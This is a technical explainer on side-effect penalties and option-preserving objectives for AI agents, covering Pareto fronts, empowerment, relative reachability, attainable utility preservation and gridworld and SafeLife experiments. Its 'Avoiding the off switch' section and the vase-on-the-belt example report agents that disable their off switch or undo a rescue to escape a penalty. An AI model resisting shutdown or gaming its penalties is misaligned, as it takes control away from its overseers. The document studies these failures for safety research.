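Once a designer has chosen a measure of options and decided whose options count, they can score every policy on progress and on retained options. The frontier, usually called the Pareto front, is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. All three of the workshop robot's cuts are on the frontier: fast (10 units of progress, 25% of future tasks still possible), middle (8 and 50%) and careful (7 and 100%).

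Larger problems have too many policies to list. A robot with 100 states and five actions in each has 5¹⁰⁰ ways of assigning one action to every state, which is about 8 followed by 69 zeros. The designer can instead combine the two scores into one and let an ordinary planning program find the best policy:

$$\text{total}=\text{progress}+\lambda\times\text{share of tasks kept}$$

Here λ is the penalty for losing all the tasks at once, so λ = 4 is the same as penalizing the robot 1 unit for each of the four tasks it rules out. Each value of λ gives one policy on the frontier, and the designer varies λ to find others.

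The designer can start with the extremes, the fast cut at λ = 0 and the careful cut at a very high λ, instead of trying values of λ at random. Both cuts total 11 when λ is 4, so the program next looks for a policy that totals more than 11 at that value. If it finds one, it repeats the search on either side of the new policy. Here it finds none, because the middle cut totals only 10, so the search ends after three runs.

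The search has missed the middle cut, although no other cut dominates it. The middle cut has a higher total than the fast one only if λ is above 8, and a higher total than the careful one only if λ is below 2, so no value of λ satisfies both conditions. A designer who instead looks for the most progress among cuts that keep at least half the tasks will find the middle cut immediately.

Drawing the frontier before deciding how much weight to give retained options also makes the choice easier for people. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) mentions a new train line that would block a beautiful view. A planner may be unable to put a number on the view but can still compare a few finished plans and pick one.

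### When a price exists for every point

The middle cut would not be a problem if the robot could choose between the other two cuts at random. If it made the fast cut two times in three and the careful cut one time in three, it would average 9 units of progress and keep half the tasks on average. That is one unit more progress than the middle cut makes while keeping the same share of tasks.

| Policy | Progress | Share of tasks kept | Total at λ = 3 | Total at λ = 4 | Total at λ = 5 |
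|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 25% | 10.75 | 11 | 11.25 |
| Middle | 8 | 50% | 9.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Careful | 7 | 100% | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Fast ⅔ of the time, careful ⅓ | 9 | 50% on average | 10.5 | 11 | 11.5 |

If coin tosses are allowed and only averages matter, the mixture dominates the middle cut, which drops off the frontier. Every point that remains has a price. The proof describes a policy by where it takes the agent. Let φ(s, a) be the share of its time, with later steps discounted, that the agent spends taking action a in state s. The full list of these shares is known as an occupancy measure. If β(s) is the chance of starting in state s, the shares must satisfy

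$$\sum_a \varphi(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\beta(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\varphi(s,a),\qquad \varphi(s,a)\ge 0$$

An agent in a given state either started there or came from another state. The argument then has three steps.

1. The conditions are linear, so if two lists of shares satisfy them, any weighted average of the two lists does too. Every list that satisfies them also belongs to some policy, as long as the policy may randomise. The possible lists therefore form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between two members never leaves it.
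2. Suppose progress and retained options are both expected totals of amounts attached to the states and actions the agent visits. Each score is then a weighted sum of the shares, and the achievable pairs of scores form a convex polygon. Each corner is the score of a policy that never randomises.
3. At any point on the upper right edge of a convex polygon, one can draw a straight line that touches the polygon without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives λ, and no policy has a higher total at that price.

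The weight λ on retaining options is always above zero, which matters at the end of the frontier where progress is highest. If two routes both earned 10 and one of them kept an extra task possible, a robot with λ = 0 might take either. Even a very small positive λ would make it choose the route that keeps the task possible.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves these results for agents that optimize long-run averages. It assumes that under any fixed policy, the agent eventually reaches the same group of recurring states wherever it starts. Irreversible actions often break this assumption, because an agent that has cut up its only sheet can never return to the states it would have visited otherwise. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves the corresponding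 result for discounted rewards without that assumption, so its version is the one to use here.

Both papers also find that neighbouring corners of the frontier almost always differ in what the agent does in just one state. Li and colleagues use this to trace the whole frontier. Their program finds a first corner by solving one ordinary planning problem. It then compares that corner with every policy that differs from it in one state, moves to those on the frontier, and repeats. For the robot with 100 states and five actions, each corner has 400 such policies to check.

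To reach a point between two corners, the agent randomises only in the state where the two policies differ. The right probabilities may not be obvious. Suppose a delivery robot's two policies differ only at one junction, where it spends 20% of its time under policy A and 60% under policy B. By Luo and Pappas's formula, the robot reaches the halfway point by taking A's turning on a quarter of its visits. It takes three times as long to return to the junction after A's turning as after B's, so choosing the two equally often would give A far too much of the robot's time.

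Each of these mixtures is optimal at some value of λ, but setting λ to that value doesn't guarantee that the agent will use the mixture. At λ = 4, the workshop robot is indifferent between the mixture, always cutting fast, and always cutting carefully. At 3.9 it always cuts fast, and at 4.1 it always cuts carefully. A small error in λ can therefore move the robot from keeping a quarter of the tasks to keeping all of them. A designer who wants the mixture has to specify its proportions or set a minimum average share of tasks to keep.

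The argument also requires that the number of options assigned to a state doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do later. Empowerment and POWER meet this condition because each assigns a fixed value to every state, but individual power may not. A person who can ask a robot to take an irreversible step has, as before, 1 bit of individual power (with ζ = 2) if the robot always obeys and 0 bits if it always refuses. If the robot tosses a coin at each request, the person has log₂(1 + ¼) = 0.32 bits, which is less than 0.5, the average of those two cases. The robot can provide 0.5 bits on average by tossing the coin in advance and telling the person the result.

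### Averages and single outcomes

Two times in three, the mixture leaves the workshop able to do only one task. If the owner cares only about the next job, this is no worse than the middle cut, since both policies give a 50% chance of being able to do that job. In that case, the mixture earns an extra unit without lowering the chance.

It's different if the owner needs some minimum every time. Suppose a contract charges the workshop 3 units whenever it can do fewer than two of the four jobs. The fast cut is then worth 7, the middle cut 8 and the careful cut 7. The mixture is also worth 7, because both of its cuts are. But someone who looked only at the mixture's averages, 9 units of progress and two possible jobs, would conclude that it never triggers the charge.

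*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) draws this distinction in general terms. One can average the possible outcomes and then judge how good that average is, or judge how good each outcome is and then average those judgments. The two methods give the same result when the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its scores. For a commitment that a workshop can make only once, judging each outcome separately is usually the right method, because the owner will get one of the outcomes rather than their average.

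The designer can also fix this by including the contract's charge in the robot's reward as a penalty, since the charge depends on how the sheet looks after the cut. The robot then makes the middle cut for any penalty below 2. It didn't choose this cut under the earlier penalty because that penalty used the share of tasks, which gave no special weight to having at least two.

More generally, the middle cut is the best choice at some price only if going from one task to two is worth at least twice as much as going from two to four. When the robot's blade is reliable, none of the measures in the earlier sections meets this condition. The share rises by 25 points in the first step and 50 in the second, and empowerment rises by 1 bit in each. POWER with random rewards comes closest, with gains of 0.17 and 0.13. But with the blade that works only 70% of the time, the middle cut both earns more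 and leaves more empowerment than the careful cut, so the careful cut drops off the frontier. It would stay on the frontier if the designer measured options by POWER.

Choosing at random is also inappropriate in some situations, such as a doctor's choice of treatment, an example given by Roijers and colleagues. They describe alternating between actions as a way to mix them without chance. If an agent has two objectives and three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and γ = 0.9, always taking the balanced action yields a total of 10 on each objective, while alternating between the other two yields 15.8 and 14.2. A workshop that received a new sheet every morning and threw out its scraps every night could likewise cut fast two days in three. With only one sheet, the robot can't alternate, so alternating is unavailable exactly when an action is a single irreversible commitment.

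If the agent may not randomise or alternate, the designer can replace the weighted sum with another formula. The best-known alternative is the Tchebycheff score, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible value on each objective and counts only the larger shortfall. The best values in the workshop are 10 units and 100% of the tasks. With a weight of 4 on the share of tasks, the fast cut falls short by 0 and 3, the middle cut by 2 and 2, and the careful cut by 3 and 0. The larger shortfalls are 3, 2 and 3, so the robot makes the middle cut. Roijers and colleagues report that the designer can select any policy on the frontier by choosing suitable weights for this score. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems for agents with several objectives, found a smoothed version the most robust of the formulas it tried on frontiers with deep dents.

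This flexibility makes planning harder. The Bellman equation relies on rewards adding up over time, but shortfalls don't add up this way. An agent that applies such a formula step by step can go wrong when its actions have random results. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example in which an agent tries to finish as fast as possible while meeting a minimum on another objective. Choosing whichever action looks best at each step leads the agent to a policy that another policy dominates. The designer also needs to know the best possible value of each objective, which a learning program can only estimate as it learns.

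### Goal-directed empowerment

The workshop has only three cuts, and someone has already scored them. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, measured a trade-off of this kind in simulated mazes. They asked how much empowerment an agent has left when it may use only ways of acting that also serve its goal. Their measure is ordinary empowerment with one added condition:

$$\bar{\mathfrak{E}}_h(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_h)} I(A_1,\dots,A_h\,;\,S_h\mid s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[Q^*(s,A_1,\dots,A_h)\big]\ge \bar Q_s$$

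Q\* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a sequence of h actions and then acts optimally. The condition excludes any mixture of sequences whose average Q\* falls below the chosen minimum. If the minimum is low, the measure equals ordinary empowerment. If the minimum is as high as possible, only the best sequences remain, and the agent has options only where several of them lead to different places.

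One way to compute the trade-off is to add a term, μ times Q\*, to the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. This term raises the probability of action sequences that serve the goal. Setting μ to 0 gives plain empowerment, and a very large μ gives the optimal policy for the task. μ is therefore a weight on reward, unlike λ, which is a weight on options. An agent will give up roughly 1/μ units of reward for one more unit of information, so the higher μ is, the less reward it will give up to keep options open.

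The agent looks one move ahead and scores each place it might reach by adding its goal-directed empowerment to μ times the average Q\* there. It includes the reward for the move and takes the move with the highest total.

In most of the mazes, the agent could move in four directions or stay put. A move worked 80% of the time and otherwise sent the agent sideways. Each step carried a penalty of 1 until the agent reached the goal. The first maze was nine squares by nine, and the agent looked two steps ahead. At μ = 0, it had an average of 1.93 bits of goal-directed empowerment and a regret of 1.78, meaning that its mixture of actions would take 1.78 more steps than the best route. As μ increased, both figures fell together to zero. At μ = 128, most squares had almost no goal-directed empowerment left, but four still had about 0.4 bits because several pairs of moves from them were equally good.

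In a larger maze, pursuing a goal reduced an agent's options most on squares in a straight line with the goal. Only one direction was best from those squares, so goal-directed empowerment was low, and it fell further as the agent got closer. An agent placed diagonally from the goal kept more options because it could set off in either of two directions and lose little.

In any single state, each point on this curve corresponds to some value of μ. Mutual information is a concave function of the mixture of actions, so averaging two mixtures gives at least the average of their information, and the curve has no dents like the one that hid the middle cut. But the curve describes mixtures of a few actions, and the regret figure assumes the agent acts optimally afterwards, so the curve isn't the frontier of the policies the agent follows. Some of those policies did far worse than the curve suggests.

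| Maze | μ | Reward given up per unit of information (1/μ) | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, one goal | 0 | no limit | Moved to the spot with the most empowerment nearby |
| Open, one goal | 0.25 | 4 | Reached the goal, through open areas where possible |
| Open, one goal | 128 | 0.008 | Took the best route |
| Tunnel before the goal | 0.03 | 33 | Stopped at the tunnel entrance |
| Tunnel before the goal | 0.04 | 25 | Stopped one square inside |
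| Tunnel before the goal | 0.17 | 6 | Went through to the goal |
| Two goals | 6.7 | 0.15 | Crossed a penalty square to avoid slippery ones |
| Two goals | 10.2 | 0.10 | Crossed the slippery squares |

The useful values of μ differ greatly between mazes, so a designer can't carry a setting over from one task to another. A value of 0.17 was enough to send the agent through the tunnel, but in the maze with two goals, 6.7 was still too low to give the best route.

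The two-goal maze also shows that an agent can keep options open while giving up almost no reward. One goal lay behind squares with a penalty of 1.5 instead of 1, and the other behind squares where the agent slipped 20% of the time instead of 1%. At both settings in the table, the agent first went up the middle of the maze, still within easy reach of both goals, and chose between them only when it had to. It gave up reward for control only after the routes divided. At μ = 6.7 it accepted the higher penalty to avoid the slippery squares, while at 10.2 it accepted the slipping, as the optimal policy does.

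### Options kept but never used

Entering the tunnel would bring the agent one step nearer the goal, which at μ = 0.03 is worth roughly 0.03 of a unit of information. The agent would lose more than that by entering, because there are so few places to go inside. The figures are the same every turn, so it stays at the entrance and loses 1 unit per turn, without limit. The regret on the curve leaves out this loss because it is calculated as if the agent will set off on the best route within a few steps.

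Catenacci Volpi and Polani interpret the stop as a lack of full commitment to the goal, in case another one replaces it. Waiting would be sensible if the agent expected new instructions soon, but it has no estimate of when the goal might change or how likely that is, so it would wait just as long if the goal were certain to stay the same. In the marsh example, waiting had value because a soil report was due within the year, but the agent at the tunnel has no comparable information coming.

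They also tried to make the calculation match the agent's actual behaviour. Q\* assumes the agent will act optimally later on, but the agent will keep trading reward for empowerment. So they replaced Q\* with the value of the agent's own policy, recomputed the empowerment, derived a new policy from it, computed that policy's value, and repeated these steps. The results oscillated and never converged, so they went back to Q\*.

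They do not give a cause, but the tunnel example suggests a likely one. Suppose the current figures are calculated as if the agent will go through the tunnel. The entrance then looks good, because it is close to the goal and also has plenty of options, so the new policy is to stop there. When the figures are recalculated for that policy, the entrance looks terrible, because the agent will never reach the goal. The next policy is to go through, which makes the entrance look good again. Neither policy is consistent with the figures it produces. A policy of going in with some probability each turn might be, for the same reason that the workshop needed a coin toss to reach the point between two cuts, but their agent always picks a single action.

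Plain empowerment avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's policy. A designer can add λ times the empowerment of each visited state to the reward and solve an ordinary planning problem. The agent may still stop in an open area if it gains more reward there each turn than it loses by waiting. Counting options only once, when the task ends, removes that incentive.

The best reason to give up some progress to keep options is that the goal might change, and Catenacci Volpi and Polani tested this directly. In an 18-by-18 maze, the optimal agent took the short route through a tunnel, while an agent with μ = 0.03 took a longer route around it. After five, six, seven or eight steps, the goal jumped to a random square, and each agent headed for the new goal by its own method. Over 10,000 simulations, the agent that had kept more options did no worse after the jump than the optimal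 agent, and in their words "might be slightly better".

This is weak support, since the test favoured keeping options. The goal always moved, the new goal could be anywhere, and the comparison began only after the change, so it left out the extra steps the detour takes when the goal stays put. Suppose the detour adds four steps if the goal stays and saves one step on average if it moves. The detour is then worth taking only if the goal moves more than 80% of the time. The agent's continuing preference for open areas may also have slowed it down on the way to the new goal. An agent that kept its options open before the change and then took the best route might have gained more, but the study did not include one.

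An agent can also score highly for options it will never use. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes an agent in a small world of blocks modelled on Minecraft. The agent could dig but couldn't climb, so any hole it dug would trap it. It usually stayed on the surface, where it could walk to at most nine places. But its empowerment score also included most of the places underground, because it could have dug down to them. It never did, since each one would have left it with fewer places to go.

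Salge and colleagues mention a stricter measure, sustainable empowerment, which counts only places from which the agent could return to where it started. This would remove the holes from the agent's score, but it would also remove every option that can be used only once. The one-time option to dig would be worth keeping if something valuable lay underground, but the agent had no goal that could make anything there valuable. An option is valuable only if the agent would use it in some circumstances, and there may be no such circumstances for an agent that cares only about options.

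### Progress that creates options

The frontier can also shrink to a single point, when one policy scores highest on both progress and options. An agent will then choose that policy whatever positive weight it gives to options. Catenacci Volpi and Polani mention earlier work in which agents that only maximised empowerment balanced a pendulum or kept a bicycle upright. An upright bicycle can go in more directions than one lying on the ground, so rewarding balance and rewarding options favour the same behaviour.

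In one of the more elaborate block worlds of Salge and colleagues, a stream of lava divided the world, and touching it would permanently end the agent's movement. The agent, which could climb this time, started on the smaller side. It had not been told to cross or given any other task. Before each action it tried 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions in a model of the world, counted the different places they led to, and moved to whichever next state had the highest count. Within about 50 turns it usually picked up a block of earth, placed it over the stream and walked across.

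The agent built the bridge without planning it. Holding a block raised the agent's count because some of the random sequences then placed the block on the lava and reached the other side. Once the agent was next to the stream, placing the block raised the count again. If the agent had also had a job on the far side, the bridge would have helped with the job as well as raising the count, so the designer would have had no trade-off to weigh.

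The same rule kept the agent alive without any penalty for dying, because a dead agent can't go anywhere else. In another world, lava slowly spread from a corner, and the agent never touched it in about 50 trials. Most often it survived by standing on a small island of earth, where it sometimes had no other safe place to go. In other trials it dug a cave and sealed the roof, or stopped the flow with a dam and a trench. The cave gave it much more room than the island. These results come from a tiny world with no randomness, and the agent had a perfect model of what each action would do. An agent that misjudged where the lava would flow could die by digging in the wrong place.

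In the block world, an irreversible action could also add options. An agent that could fly had no use for earth, so it dug out the centre of its world and destroyed the blocks, which gave it more space to move in. A penalty on every irreversible action would have discouraged this, although the flying agent lost nothing by digging. A climbing agent in the same world used the earth to build staircases, so it would have needed the blocks that the flying agent destroyed. Salge and colleagues calculated how many places each kind of agent could reach in the other's finished world, and both could reach fewer than in their own.

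## Charging an agent for the options it closes

So far the workshop robot has received a fixed penalty λ for every job its cut rules out. To define this penalty, the designer made four decisions: to measure options by counting jobs, to compare the sheet after the cut with the sheet before it, to ignore any gains, and to set the size of the penalty for each lost job. These decisions were easy because only the robot changes anything in the workshop. Where other people and processes also change things, a careless decision can make an agent take food away from a diner or smash a vase it has just rescued.

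In general, the agent's reward for action a_t becomes

$$r'(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,\frac{d(s_{t+1};\,b_{t+1})}{c}$$

Here b is the baseline, the state that the designer compares the result with. The function d measures how much the agent's options differ between the baseline and the result, and includes the rule about gains and losses. The scale c keeps charges comparable across tasks.

### Relative reachability

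Krakovna and colleagues measure options by how easily an agent can get from one state to another. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get there. With γ_r = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. With γ_r = 1, distance stops mattering, and R is the chance of ever arriving.

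The simplest penalty is 1 − R(s; b), which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, whether the action breaks one vase or a hundred. In the box puzzle from the first section, neither push can be exactly undone, so both receive the same penalty and the agent takes the shorter path, which puts the box in the corner. This happened with every baseline that Krakovna and colleagues tried.

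Their alternative, *relative reachability*, looks at every state the agent might want to get to, and averages the losses:

$$d_{RR}(s;b)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(b;x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

If the workshop's four finished pieces are the only states that count, and γ_r = 1, the penalty is 0.75 for the fast cut, 0.5 for the middle cut and 0 for the careful cut. In the box puzzle, the corner push now carries a larger penalty than the sideways push, so the agent takes the longer path.

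The measure still responds only weakly to very large losses. Suppose a room holds a hundred vases and the state records which are intact. Breaking one vase rules out the half of all states in which it is whole. Breaking a second rules out half of the remaining states. The penalty is 0.5 for one broken vase, 0.75 for two, and just under 1 for a hundred, which is less than twice the penalty for the first. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps learned from their feedback. If the hundred states in which exactly one vase survives had equal weight and the rest had none, each breakage would add the same penalty.

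An agent that destroys one option and creates another may have as much empowerment as before, in which case a penalty for lost empowerment would be zero. Relative reachability counts the lost state regardless of what the agent gains elsewhere.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, put goals in the place of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, R₁ to R_n, which need not include whatever the designer really wants. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) then compares how well the agent could pursue each goal after an action a with how well it could pursue the goal after ∅, the action of doing nothing:

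$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|,\qquad \text{Scale}(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

In the general formula above, this penalty takes the place of d, and this scale takes the place of c.

Dividing by the scale keeps the penalty the same if a designer writes all the auxiliary rewards in cents instead of dollars. If there is one goal per state and only decreases count, the penalty becomes a version of relative reachability.

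The agent can learn all these quantities from the same experience. Each time it acts, it goes through the following steps.

1. It takes action a in state s and sees that it has arrived in s′.
2. For each auxiliary goal, it computes a target, R_i(s, a) + γ max Q_i(s′, a′), and moves its estimate of Q_i(s, a) a fraction α of the way there.
3. It works out the penalty and scale from those estimates and subtracts the charge from its task reward.
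4. It updates the Q-function for the charged reward in the same way, and uses that function to choose actions.

The penalty changes while the auxiliary estimates are still poor, but Turner and colleagues prove that both the penalty and the agent's Q-function eventually converge under the usual conditions for this kind of learning. AUP also needs less memory than relative reachability, which compares every pair of states. In a world with 1,000 states and five actions, relative reachability compares a million pairs, while AUP with 30 goals stores 150,000 auxiliary values.

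### Three baselines

The choice of baseline affects behaviour more than the choice between these two measures.

| Baseline | What the designer compares the present with | Bad behaviour it can provoke |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as the agent found it | Resisting changes that other people or natural processes cause |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | Undoing a good deed to cancel the charge |
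| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Ignoring effects that arrive later |

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate the first problem in a small simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, who eats it. The agent has to get to a goal square and can reach it equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so when the starting state is the baseline, the agent is penalized for the customer's meal even though it didn't cause it. With this baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt under both relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure.

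The inaction baseline removes that problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates another when the agent's task is to prevent something. In a second world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every step. If the penalty is 1 per step and the agent rescues the vase at step 3 of 20, its penalties will total about 17 by the end. It can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Several versions of the penalty led agents to do this.

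An agent should sometimes undo what it has done. Naiff and Goel give the example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and ought to close it afterwards. They expect more harm when an agent reverses something it did long ago, since people may have made plans around the change. They also describe a 2022 proposal by Griffin and colleagues that penalizes the agent by γd_{t+1} − d_t, the change in distance from the baseline since the previous step. In the discounted sum of these penalties, everything cancels except γ^T d_T, the distance at the end. The robot can then open the door without penalty as long as it closes it before it finishes. But if the baseline is a world without the robot, it can still lower its total penalty by putting the rescued vase back.

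AUP uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it. Putting the vase back would not cancel that penalty. Turner and colleagues connect each baseline to an assumption about people. The starting-state baseline makes sense if people had arranged the world as they wanted it before the agent arrived, and the stepwise baseline makes sense if they keep rearranging it in response to what the agent does.

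The weakness of the stepwise comparison is that it stops too soon. If the agent puts a vase *on* the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would break whether or not the agent acted at that step, so the agent never pays. Krakovna and colleagues' solution is to imagine the agent doing nothing from both states onwards, and to compare the two futures at every later step. For a source of value x, such as having the vase in one piece, they compute

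$$RV_x(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,V_x(s_k)$$

where s_k is the state after k further steps of inaction. Suppose the vase is beyond saving after two steps, and γ = 0.99. The future with the vase on the belt is worth 1 − 0.99², or 0.02, and the future with it on the table is worth 1. The agent pays for a loss of 0.98 at the moment it puts the vase down, where a direct comparison of the two present states would have charged almost nothing.

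Doing nothing must also be a sensible baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car does no damage, so the agent is not penalized for it. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but someone would then have to define the equivalent for every other task.

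### Avoiding the off switch

When an effect is delayed, the charge can also miss the most important option that the people in charge could lose, which is shutting the agent down. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on for good is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. Turner and colleagues put the value of doing nothing at the first step at 249, because an agent pursuing this goal could still disable the switch at the second. The charge for disabling the switch under the one-step comparison is therefore 250 − 249 = 1. If the comparison instead assumes that the agent does nothing until it is shut down, when the goal is worth nothing, the charge is 250.

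With the λ of 0.67 used in their experiments, and after dividing by the scale of 249, the first charge is less than 0.003. The reward for the task is 1, so the agent would disable the switch. The second charge is about 0.67, which is still less than the reward. But reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, and this adds another charge of 0.67. These last two charges together exceed the reward, which probably explains why AUP with a long enough look-ahead doesn't disable the switch.

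All this depends on penalizing gains as well as losses. An agent that stays on can pursue every goal better than one that is off, so a rule that counts only losses doesn't penalize it for avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues likewise found that, with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the off switch, while agents penalized for any change mostly did not.

The two groups got different results with the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues report that agents left the switch alone under every penalty with that baseline, while Turner and colleagues' agent disabled it. This may be because they weighted the penalty differently. Turner and colleagues kept the weight, λ, at 0.67 and note that their agent would have behaved correctly with λ above 1. Krakovna and colleagues tried weights up to 300 in each world and kept the one that scored best on a performance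 measure hidden from the agent, though a designer with such a measure would have little need for the penalty.

Penalizing an agent for gaining options can discourage it from doing good. Suppose there are eight auxiliary jobs, each worth 10, and the workshop robot has the tools for four of them. If it does nothing, its total is 40. If it fetches a tool that makes the other four possible, its total rises to 80, and the penalty divided by the scale is 1. It would receive the same penalty for destroying the whole sheet. The agent in the last section that bridged a stream of lava would also have been penalized for the places it made reachable.

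### The five gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids, each built around one kind of mistake. In "Options" the agent could push a crate into a corner. In "Damage" it could bump into a pacing person, and in "Correction" it could disable its off switch. "Offset" reused the example of the vase on the belt. In "Interference" the agent could block a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task. If it made the mistake, the researchers subtracted 2 from its score but did not show the agent this penalty.

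They gave AUP no information about any of these mistakes. Its 30 auxiliary goals each assigned a random reward between 0 and 1 to every state. They then changed one design choice at a time. All the agents except the standard and model-free ones had a perfect model of their world and planned nine steps ahead.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
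| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model to look ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, charging only for losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

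The failures are the ones we would expect from the reasoning about baselines and gains. The version of relative reachability tested here used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses, and it failed the two tests that those choices make hard. Turner and colleagues expect it would have passed all five with AUP's choices. So the table is good evidence for the stepwise baseline, but little evidence about whether goals are a better measure than states. It also shows that a penalty can do harm, since the agent with no penalty passed Offset and Interference while some penalised agents didn't.

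Random goals worked surprisingly well, and five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this to mean that the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. A rough calculation supports this. A patient agent with a random goal mostly wants to reach that goal's best state. If a side effect puts half of all states out of reach, each goal has a 50% chance of losing its best state, and the chance that at least one of five goals does is 97%. If the side effect rules out only 1% of states, that chance falls to 5%. Random goals should therefore be more reliable for detecting the loss of a whole object than for detecting a minor restriction.

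These grids also had no penalty for moving, so each extra step reduced the agent's reward by only 0.4%. Even a small penalty for closing options could therefore make a detour worthwhile.

### SafeLife

A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved to a much larger test, SafeLife. This game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent walks around creating and destroying cells. It earns reward for building patterns in marked areas or removing red cells, but none for sparing the green patterns in its way. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

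SafeLife has billions of states, while the gridworlds had dozens, and Turner and colleagues judged that learning values for fully random goals would take far too much experience. A penalty based on such goals would probably also have stopped working. The best of N random rewards averages N/(N + 1), so losing half of 50 states lowers the best attainable reward from 0.98 to 0.96, while losing half of a billion states lowers it by about a billionth.

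They used a single auxiliary goal instead. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning to collect that reward. It spent the last 3.9 million learning its real task under the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares the result with an agent trained with the same algorithm, PPO, but without a penalty.

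| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with random sources of new cells | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

Oddly, a penalty raised the reward in two of the four tasks. It couldn't have raised a perfect agent's reward, but these agents were still learning, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide them towards useful behaviour.

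A much simpler penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting value, led to fewer side effects than AUP in two tasks but also to less reward. It had an advantage because little changes by itself in three of the tasks. In the task with random sources of new cells, comparing against the starting state failed as it had in the sushi restaurant, and the agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

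The researchers tested the agents on the same eight levels used for training. When they increased the number of levels, side effects tended to rise, though the AUP agent still caused fewer than the unpenalised agent in every setting. The AUP agent became more cautious when the penalty's weight, λ, was 0.5, and it stopped moving at higher values.

These experiments are now six years old, and the agents in them were far weaker than current ones. Some later work is theoretical. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, treats avoiding side effects as a game in which the agent learns its real goal only after it has begun to act. The agent is then like the council waiting for a soil survey, and has the same reason not to drain the marsh. Naiff and Goel describe a proposal by Krakovna and others, also from 2020, that rewards an agent for remaining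 able to carry out future tasks, judged against a baseline. They consider it equivalent to relative reachability when each action has only one possible result.

### Charging for irreversibility directly

Both methods need a baseline and either a list of goals or a table of states. In 2021, Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed estimating irreversibility from the order of events alone. *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) describes the 2021 program as taking two states from the agent's records and estimating how often one comes after the other. If each comes first about half the time, the agent can probably go back and forth between them. If broken vases always come after whole ones, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. The agent then avoids actions whose irreversibility score passes a fixed threshold.

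The estimate depends on what the agent happens to do. A robot that always leaves a room by the same door and never returns produces records in which the corridor always comes after the room, even though the robot could have walked back at any time.

Sorstkins and colleagues use a simpler estimate. For each state and action, Φ(s, a) is the share of occasions on which the agent was back in s within K steps, with more weight on recent ones. The reward becomes

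$$r'=r-\lambda\,\big(1-\Phi(s,a)\big)$$

A second mechanism is rollback. If an action turns out much worse than the agent expected, the program returns the agent to the state it was in before the action.

They tested this on two standard beginner exercises, each over 100,000 episodes. In Cliff Walking, which has 48 squares, the agent loses 1 point per step and 100 for stepping off a cliff, which also sends it back to the start. In Taxi, which has 500 states, it loses 10 points for picking up or dropping off a passenger in the wrong place.

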